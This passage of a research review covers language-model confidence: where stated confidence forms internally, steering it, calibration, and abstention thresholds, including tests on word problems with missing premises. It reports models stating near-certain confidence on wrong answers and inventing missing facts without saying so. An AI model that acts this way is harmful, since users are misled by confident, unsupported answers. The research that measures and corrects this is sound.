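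The model's probabilities can hold information that counting answers misses. Dropping the solutions with low $C$ raised DeepSeek-R1-8B's HMMT score by 13 points, or about four problems in a contest of about 30. Weighting alone barely changed the score, presumably because $C$ varies too little between solutions to overturn a majority. The gain for Qwen3-32B was under 3 points. Yang and colleagues also report that right and wrong solutions overlap considerably in confidence, and that some wrong ones have high confidence.

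### When the stated number takes shape

These signals come from the probabilities a model assigns to the text it writes. The confidence number it states could summarize those probabilities or come from a separate assessment, which the model could make while answering or only when asked for the number. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated both points in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

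The prompt contained a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" with a colon. A language model processes text in order, so its internal activity at the line break cannot depend on the later request for its confidence. If the model works out its confidence only when asked, changing that activity should not particularly affect the phrase it chooses.

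It did make a difference, in several experiments:

- **Adding a direction.** The researchers subtracted the average activity for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones, using only answers that were right. Adding this difference at the line break raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered confidence. The effect was greatest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon it peaked later, in layers 30 to 35.
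- **Restoring activity.** They replaced the answer with an uninformative average, which reduced confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activity at the line break, in layer 25 alone, brought back 24 percent of the lost confidence. Restoring it at the next token brought back none.
- **Swapping questions.** Moving the line-break activity from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the second question and its answer stayed the same.
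- **Blocking connections.** With a shorter prompt, they stopped the final colon from drawing on the line break, which changed the stated number in about 21 percent of cases. Cutting the colon off from the question and the answer changed it in about 10 percent, no more than a control.

The most likely explanation is that the model forms an assessment of its answer just after giving it, then retrieves that assessment when asked for its confidence. The assessment is probably stored in other places besides the line break. With the longer prompt, cutting the direct connection from the line break to the colon had no effect, apparently because the information could pass through the tokens in between.

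This assessment does more than summarize token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, and the activity at the line break explained a further 38 percent.

The model's stated confidence contains information beyond its token probabilities, but it predicted correctness slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token probability of the answer. Some of that added information must therefore be unrelated to whether the answer is right. The comparison favours token probabilities because the answers were a few words long, with no working for the model to copy them from.

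Kumaran and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigMath, the set of math problems Damani and colleagues used for training. Gemma got 40.2 percent right, apparently without writing out its working. Restoring and swapping activity at the line break again changed its confidence, but doing the same at the next token again did not. The paper reports no calibration error or AUROC for these problems, so it gives evidence of where confidence in a mathematical answer forms, but not of whether that confidence was lower for wrong answers.

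### Components that raise the number

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that push stated confidence up. They had replaced wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B with the correct ones, and they searched using only the cases where this sharply lowered confidence. Their measure was the model's average raw score for high numbers, such as 90, minus its average raw score for low ones, such as 15. They estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the change in this measure.

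The components that contributed most to the preference for high numbers were in the middle and later layers. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components on one question set were also in the top ten on both other sets. Cutting the top 3,000 of the 527,743 connections counted in Qwen removed 75 to 79 percent of its preference for high numbers.

In a control experiment, replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered the measure by 8.5 on average, compared with 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase. All three replacements identified mostly the same components. These components raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and whether the replacement is correct makes little difference. This is partly because the researchers selected cases in which removing the model's own answer reduced its confidence. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence,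 the search found a completely different top ten. Those components might hold a signal of correctness, but the researchers did not study them further.

They then altered the top ten components while the model was stating its confidence. One method replaced the components' activity with its average over the prompts that contained correct answers. The other subtracted part of the difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt, at an adjustable strength. The table gives results for PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity.

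| Alteration | Llama ECE | Llama Brier | Qwen ECE | Qwen Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Replacement with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Subtraction, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Subtraction, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| Subtraction, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

If Llama answers about 20 percent of PopQA questions correctly, which is consistent with its unaltered scores, the alteration produced a near-zero ECE of 0.018 mostly by replacing a constant high number with a constant low one. A model that gets 20 percent of its answers right and states 20 percent every time has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, nearly the same as the 0.161 in the table.

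At strength 0.5, Llama's ECE was worse but its Brier score was better, so its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The setting with the best calibration was not the most useful for finding mistakes.

The subtraction went too far for Qwen at strength 0.8. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170, exactly what a model with 17 percent accuracy would get by stating 0 percent every time. If Qwen's accuracy was 17 percent, the best Brier score it could get by always stating the same confidence would be 0.141. At strength 0.5 it scored 0.130, which is better. Some information survived a moderate correction in both models.

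The same alterations helped less on multiple-choice questions, where they lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.281 to 0.188 at best. Ordinary recalibration, which leaves the model's internals unchanged, is also a strong alternative. Platt scaling of the stated numbers, fitted on half of the PopQA answers, gave Llama an ECE of 0.008.

### From factual questions to arithmetic

Apart from the BigMath test, these experiments used factual and general-knowledge questions, and there are reasons to expect weaker internal signals on word problems. A model can check a remembered fact against other things it has learned about the subject, but to check whether 28 is the right number of pencils it has to redo the calculation, which it may not manage in the few tokens between its answer and its stated confidence. The final steps of a wrong solution are also often correct, as 168 ÷ 6 = 28 is, so there may be no error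 near the answer to detect.

Researchers could look for signs of error inside a model by changing one step in a correct solution, carrying the error through to the answer, and measuring whether this changes the model's internal activity after the answer. If the activity changes but the stated confidence stays at 99 percent, the activity would contain a sign of the error that the stated number leaves out.

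Written reasoning also changes where the model holds information about its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their trivia experiments on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, which chose "Almost certain" for about 92 percent of its answers. Restoring the activity at the line break still brought back some confidence, but disrupting it no longer had more effect than the control. Information about the coming confidence statement built up during the reasoning and was strongest at its last token, so the model did not need the copy at the line break.

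Disrupting activity at the final colon, immediately before the number, still changed Magistral's confidence considerably. Zhao and colleagues made their alterations at the same point, so their method might lower a model's stated confidence after a worked solution as well. But it would not bring in evidence of a mistake from earlier in the working.

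## What happens when stated confidence decides whether to answer

A program that passes a language model's answers on to users can show an answer only if the model's stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise decline to answer. Researchers call this *selective answering*, and the share of questions answered is the *coverage*. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

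### The threshold at which answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which blames right-or-wrong grading for encouraging guesses, proposes this rule for tests. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

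The expected score from answering is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so $t$ is the threshold for answering. A wrong answer loses 1 point when $t$ is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. The paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to $t=0$.

### The 2023 models at a threshold of 75 percent

The four models that Groot and Valdenegro-Toro tested solved between 25 and 93 of 100 GSM8K problems, with mean confidence between 95 and 100 percent. The table applies the rule to these models at $t=0.75$, assuming that each model stated the same confidence, above 75 percent, after every answer.

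| Model | Right answers | Score with stated confidence | Score after recalibration | Score if it declined only its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 72 | 72 | 93 |
| PaLM 2 | 56 | −76 | 0 | 56 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 43 | −128 | 0 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25 | −200 | 0 | 25 |

GPT-3.5 answers all 100 problems, earning 25 points and losing 225, so it would have scored higher by answering none. GPT-4 earns 93 points and loses 21, which is a good result, but the confidence threshold did not contribute to it. GPT-4 states the same confidence for its seven wrong answers as for its right ones, so no threshold can remove the wrong answers while keeping the right ones.

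When a model always states the same confidence, recalibration replaces that number with the model's accuracy, which is 25 percent for GPT-3.5 and 93 percent for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 then declines every problem and scores 0, which is 200 points better than before but gives up its 25 right answers. GPT-4 still answers everything. With $t=0.95$, where a mistake loses 19 points, GPT-4 would score −40 before recalibration and 0 after it. A recalibrated constant can settle whether to use a model on a certain kind of problem, but it cannot help choose among the model's answers.

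Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to train OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to state better-calibrated confidence in its answers to factual questions. Two of the three trained versions stated 29 percent confidence in about 99 percent of their answers. Their Brier scores were much better than those of the original model, whose stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum. But using their stated confidence to decide whether to answer, with a threshold of 0.75, gave a score of 0.000, the same as declining every question.

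### Coverage without a gain in accuracy

Selective answering normally trades coverage for accuracy: as the threshold rises, the program gives fewer answers, and more of them are right. The average score per question combines the two:

$$\text{score}=\text{coverage}\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the answers given}-t}{1-t}$$

If the confidence never varies, a threshold can only produce coverage of 100 percent or zero. The program could reach 50 percent by choosing at random which answers to give, but their expected accuracy would not change. GPT-3.5 would give 50 answers, about a quarter of them right, and score about −100 instead of −200. This shrinks the loss but never produces a gain, because the score is positive only when the accuracy of the given answers exceeds $t$.

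A model can score higher when its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One of the invented models in the first section wrote 96 percent for each of nine right answers and 44 percent for its one mistake. At $t=0.75$, it gives only the nine right answers and scores 9. The equally accurate model that wrote 98 percent every time gives all ten answers and scores 6.

A threshold can't filter out any answers if all the stated confidence values are above it, even if the values vary. Most of the values that Xiong and colleagues collected were between 80 and 100 percent, so a threshold of 75 percent would have let nearly all those answers through. That would probably have included most of GPT-4's wrong answers on GSM8K under the answer-only prompt, although its AUROC there was 0.81. In such a case, recalibration also helps with choosing answers, because it can move the lower values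 below the threshold and leave the higher ones above it.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

The alternative is to tell the model the rule and let it choose whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends putting the threshold $t$ in a test's instructions, much as the instructions for some human exams, including India's JEE, include the penalty for wrong answers. A model that followed the rule would decline more often as $t$ rose, without having to state its confidence.

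Moon tested this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training, using 1,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. With the rule stated at $t=0.75$, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always declining, losing 0.23 to 1.08 points per question. When they had to answer, they got 35 to 61 percent right.

On 500 of the questions, Moon varied the threshold and tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions the models declined to answer.

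| Model | Rule only, $t=0.5$ | Rule only, $t=0.9$ | With extra line, $t=0.5$ | With extra line, $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

At $t=0.75$, the extra line raised the average share of declined questions from 20 to 91 percent, but changing the threshold had almost no effect. A model that already declines 93 percent of questions can't decline many more, but Phi-4 could have, and its share also hardly changed with the threshold. Other wording affected the average too. Asking for a brief reply lowered it from 20 to 9 percent, and it was 55 percent when the prompt permitted declining without giving a threshold.

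Without the extra line, the models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent if the model's estimate of its chances stays the same. This happened on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and on 40 percent for the worst version. Moon notes that stating a different threshold might itself change the estimate.

One explanation is that the models had no good estimate to compare with the threshold. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A model that followed the rule only gradually could score as low as 0.22, which is still well above that average. Some models also relied partly on their own assessment of the answer, so the test does not completely separate a poor estimate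 from a failure to apply the rule.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a scoring rule instead of a threshold: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected score when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p-(1-p)>0.4$, or $p>0.7$. The prompt also asked for a stated confidence and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers made it guess so they could check whether the answer it had withheld was right.

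Some runs gave GPT-5 mini extreme payoffs. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100 raises the probability of being correct at which answering breaks even from 70 to over 99 percent. The model should have become far more careful, but the share of wrong answers among those it gave went from 41.8 to 42.5 percent. In another run, declining earned 40 points, more than any answer could earn, yet the model still answered 68 percent of the problems it was able to get right.

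In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. As the threshold rose, the model declined more questions and the answers it gave became more accurate.

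GPT-4o did not use the confidence threshold as instructed. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to its decisions and found that when its confidence was 80 percent, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only about 46 percent. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. According to Moon, GPT-4o declined 47 percent of the questions even at a threshold of 10 percent, although a random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time.

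The wording of the instruction also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100 percent.

Moon also describes a later test of four leading models by Kalai and colleagues, who proposed the rule. Those models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had declined every question. Larger models therefore seem to respond to a stated threshold more than small ones do, but they don't seem to follow it well enough to benefit.

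### What a decision to decline depends on

Kumaran and colleagues also studied declining to answer when the model is given no threshold. They first asked the questions with four options and recorded confidence both as the rescaled token probability and as a phrase, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", that the model chose in a separate prompt. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, for declining.

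GPT-4o got 63.7 percent of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When a fifth option let it decline, it declined 56.6 percent of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1 percent. Its token probabilities could have been a much better basis for choosing which questions to answer, since they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence values of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, keeping the same number of answers, but those with the highest token probabilities, would have given an accuracy of over 90 percent.

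GPT-4o's decisions to answer or decline depended loosely on its confidence. Each 10-point rise in the rescaled token probability made declining about 12 points less likely, and the model was equally likely to answer or decline when that probability was about 77 percent. Question difficulty predicted little once confidence was taken into account. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and this warning may partly explain why the model declined.

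Stated confidence helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. This held for GPT-4o, Gemma, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. In all four, however, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

The stated phrase cannot have caused the decisions, because the model gave it in a separate prompt and could not see it when choosing whether to answer. Most likely, stated confidence and declining to answer both depend on an internal assessment that the token probabilities only partly reflect. In Gemma, activity just before the answer predicted each measure of confidence largely independently of the other.

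The researchers then changed that activity. Gemma normally declined 28.2 percent of questions. Pushing the activity in the direction associated with high confidence lowered that share to 7.0 percent, and pushing it the other way raised the share to 66.5 percent. This is strong evidence that an internal signal of confidence controls whether Gemma answers. But the signal was a poor guide to correctness. As the share of questions Gemma answered fell from 93 to 33.5 percent, its accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7 to 59.2 percent.

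In Moon's smaller models, stated confidence was weakly linked to whether the model answered. The models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. This difference disappeared with a simpler grading program, which counted almost no responses from three of the four models as declining to answer.

Asking a model to state its confidence can also affect whether it answers. When Zong and colleagues removed this request from their prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56 to 25 percent. They conclude that stating a confidence keeps the model from declining indiscriminately, since without the request it withheld many correct answers.

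By the announced payoffs, however, the version without the request did better. About 74 percent of its answers were right, above the 70 percent needed to break even, compared with 64.5 percent for the full prompt. It averaged 0.42 points per question, while the full prompt averaged 0.34 and always declining would have earned 0.40. The full prompt also scored below 0.40 on the other two models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, so declining every question would have earned more than using it on any of the three. Zong and colleagues were measuring how well the models chose which questions to decline, not how many points they earned.

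### Thresholds applied outside the model

If a program makes the comparison, the model cannot ignore the rule. Zong and colleagues tested this by keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence until coverage matched that of their full prompt. For GPT-5 mini, 32.3 percent of the answers kept were wrong, compared with 35.5 percent when the model decided which questions to answer. The figures were 33.0 and 32.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 57.1 and 51.5 percent for Llama 3 8B. Stated confidence was therefore a usable basis for selecting answers to these factual questions, at least for the two newer models.

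Moon recalibrated P(True) with isotonic regression, then applied an outside threshold, $t$. As $t$ rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.9, coverage fell from 46 to 17 and 4 percent, and accuracy rose from 71 to 82 and 89 percent. A constant confidence value cannot provide this trade between coverage and accuracy. The trade depended, however, on having labelled answers to similar questions. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the score at $t=0.75$ was worse than for always declining.

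*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on one model, Qwen3-14B, using 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. The thresholds were 0.65 and 0.85. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earned $1-t$ and a wrong one lost $t$, which is the earlier rule multiplied by $1-t$.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA answers wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open answers wrong | NQ-Open score |
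|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| P(True) | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

Recalibration left the AUROC on TriviaQA unchanged at 0.779 but turned a loss into a small gain. The original P(True) values were too high, and lowering them made the program decline to answer far more often. At the threshold of 0.85, it answered only two of the 2,000 questions.

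The trained selector is a second version of the model that learned to judge answers using 8,000 examples marked right or wrong. It raised the AUROC to 0.852, so the program could give more answers with fewer mistakes. On NQ-Open it was still slightly worse than always declining. All the recalibration used TriviaQA answers, and the model was much less accurate on NQ-Open.

Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to decline. Their comparisons of different training settings were inconclusive, with results that varied between runs. They point out a difficulty that would affect any model that nearly always answers. The training compares the reward for each response with the average reward for other responses to the same question. If $z_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every response in the group is an answer, the comparison is

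$$(z_i-t)-\operatorname{mean}(z_j-t)=z_i-\operatorname{mean}(z_j)$$

If none of the model's responses decline to answer, the threshold cancels out. The model then learns to prefer right answers, as it would with an ordinary correctness reward, but learns nothing about when to decline.

Moon had some success training on examples. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained at four thresholds answered 64 percent of questions at $t=0.3$, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75. But the effect was fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered at 0.75 to 93 percent.

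All four of these studies used factual questions, so their coverage and accuracy figures do not carry over to word problems. The scoring rule still applies, and confidence still needs to vary with correctness. On GSM8K, the numerical confidence that the 2023 models stated mostly did not vary this way, while agreement among repeated answers came much closer to doing so.

### Word problems with a missing premise

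Every threshold described so far depends on the question having an answer. If the pencil problem left out how many pencils the teachers hand out, no number would be a justified answer, but a model that answered 12 with 98 percent confidence would still pass almost any threshold. Recalibrating on complete problems would not fix this, because the corrected confidence would reflect the model's accuracy on solvable problems.

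Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 274 problems for *Ask, Condition or Abstain* by removing or changing a necessary fact in ordinary mathematical, logical and everyday problems. Three people with graduate degrees checked them. In one of the originals, a student in a ten-problem contest gains 5 points for each right answer, loses 2 for each wrong one and finishes with 29 points, so seven answers were right. In the altered version, right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, but no amounts are given. The paper describes a response that gives a number based on made-up point values.

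GPT-5 sorted each response into one of five types, each with a fixed score. The examples here are for the incomplete pencil problem.

| Type of response | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Invents the missing fact without saying so | 12 | 0 |
| Answers with a stated assumption | 12, if the teachers hand out 96 | 25 |
| Declines | There is not enough information | 50 |
| Gives a formula | $(168-x)/6$, where $x$ is the number handed out | 75 |
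| Asks for the missing fact | How many pencils do the teachers hand out? | 100 |

In a check on samples of responses from two models, people agreed with GPT-5's labels about 95 and 98 percent of the time.

GPT-5 averaged 20, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 4. With an average of 20, at most 40 percent of GPT-5's responses can have scored 50 or more, so it must have given a definite, unsupported answer to at least 60 percent of the problems, whether or not it stated its assumption. These figures are uncertain because the paper's scores for the separate types of missing fact do not match its overall scores.

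Tong and colleagues also compared training methods on three smaller models. The table gives the score on the incomplete problems, then accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 / 83.7% | 29.2 / 88.0% | 3.3 / 80.4% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 / 93.9% | 5.3 / 94.8% | 6.2 / 84.2% |
| Added reward for "I don't know" | 48.7 / 88.0% | 49.4 / 89.7% | 51.3 / 83.3% |
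| Added rewards for asking, formulas and declining | 51.7 / 91.5% | 57.2 / 90.6% | 53.6 / 81.4% |

Rewarding only correct answers made both Qwen models better at GSM8K but much worse at recognizing incomplete problems. It did not have this effect on Llama, which had almost no ability to recognize them beforehand. Unlike Llama, the Qwen models had first been trained on examples that the researchers generated. The reward may therefore have undone what the Qwen models had just learned from those examples, rather than any caution they had before that training.

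One line in the prompt could make a large difference, as in Moon's experiments. Tong and colleagues took the Qwen3-8B model that had been trained only for correct answers and tested it on UMWP, an earlier set of unanswerable math word problems. It scored 8.8, which means that it declined, gave a formula or asked for more information in at most 18 percent of its responses. When it was instructed in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, it declined to answer 74 percent of the problems.

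The model may have already detected the gaps and lacked only an accepted way to respond. Or it may have used the suggested reply whenever a problem looked hard. Distinguishing these explanations would require its results on solvable problems with the same line added, which Tong and colleagues do not report. Qwen3-8B scored only 9.6 on the 274 new problems when given a more general prompt to express its uncertainty.

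The source of the training problems also affected the score. TreeCut, an earlier collection, makes problems unanswerable by removing one of the facts needed to reach the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 15.4 on the new problems after training on examples made this way, 47.4 after training on SUM, another earlier set, and 51.7 after training on the researchers' own examples. Those examples had an advantage because the same process produced the test problems.

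Teaching a model to spot missing facts lowered its accuracy on complete problems. In a shorter training run with Qwen3-8B, raising the share of incomplete problems from 10 to 50 percent increased the score on the new problems from 28 to 53, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 92.5 to 82.1 percent. Some of that drop may have come from the model declining problems it could have solved.
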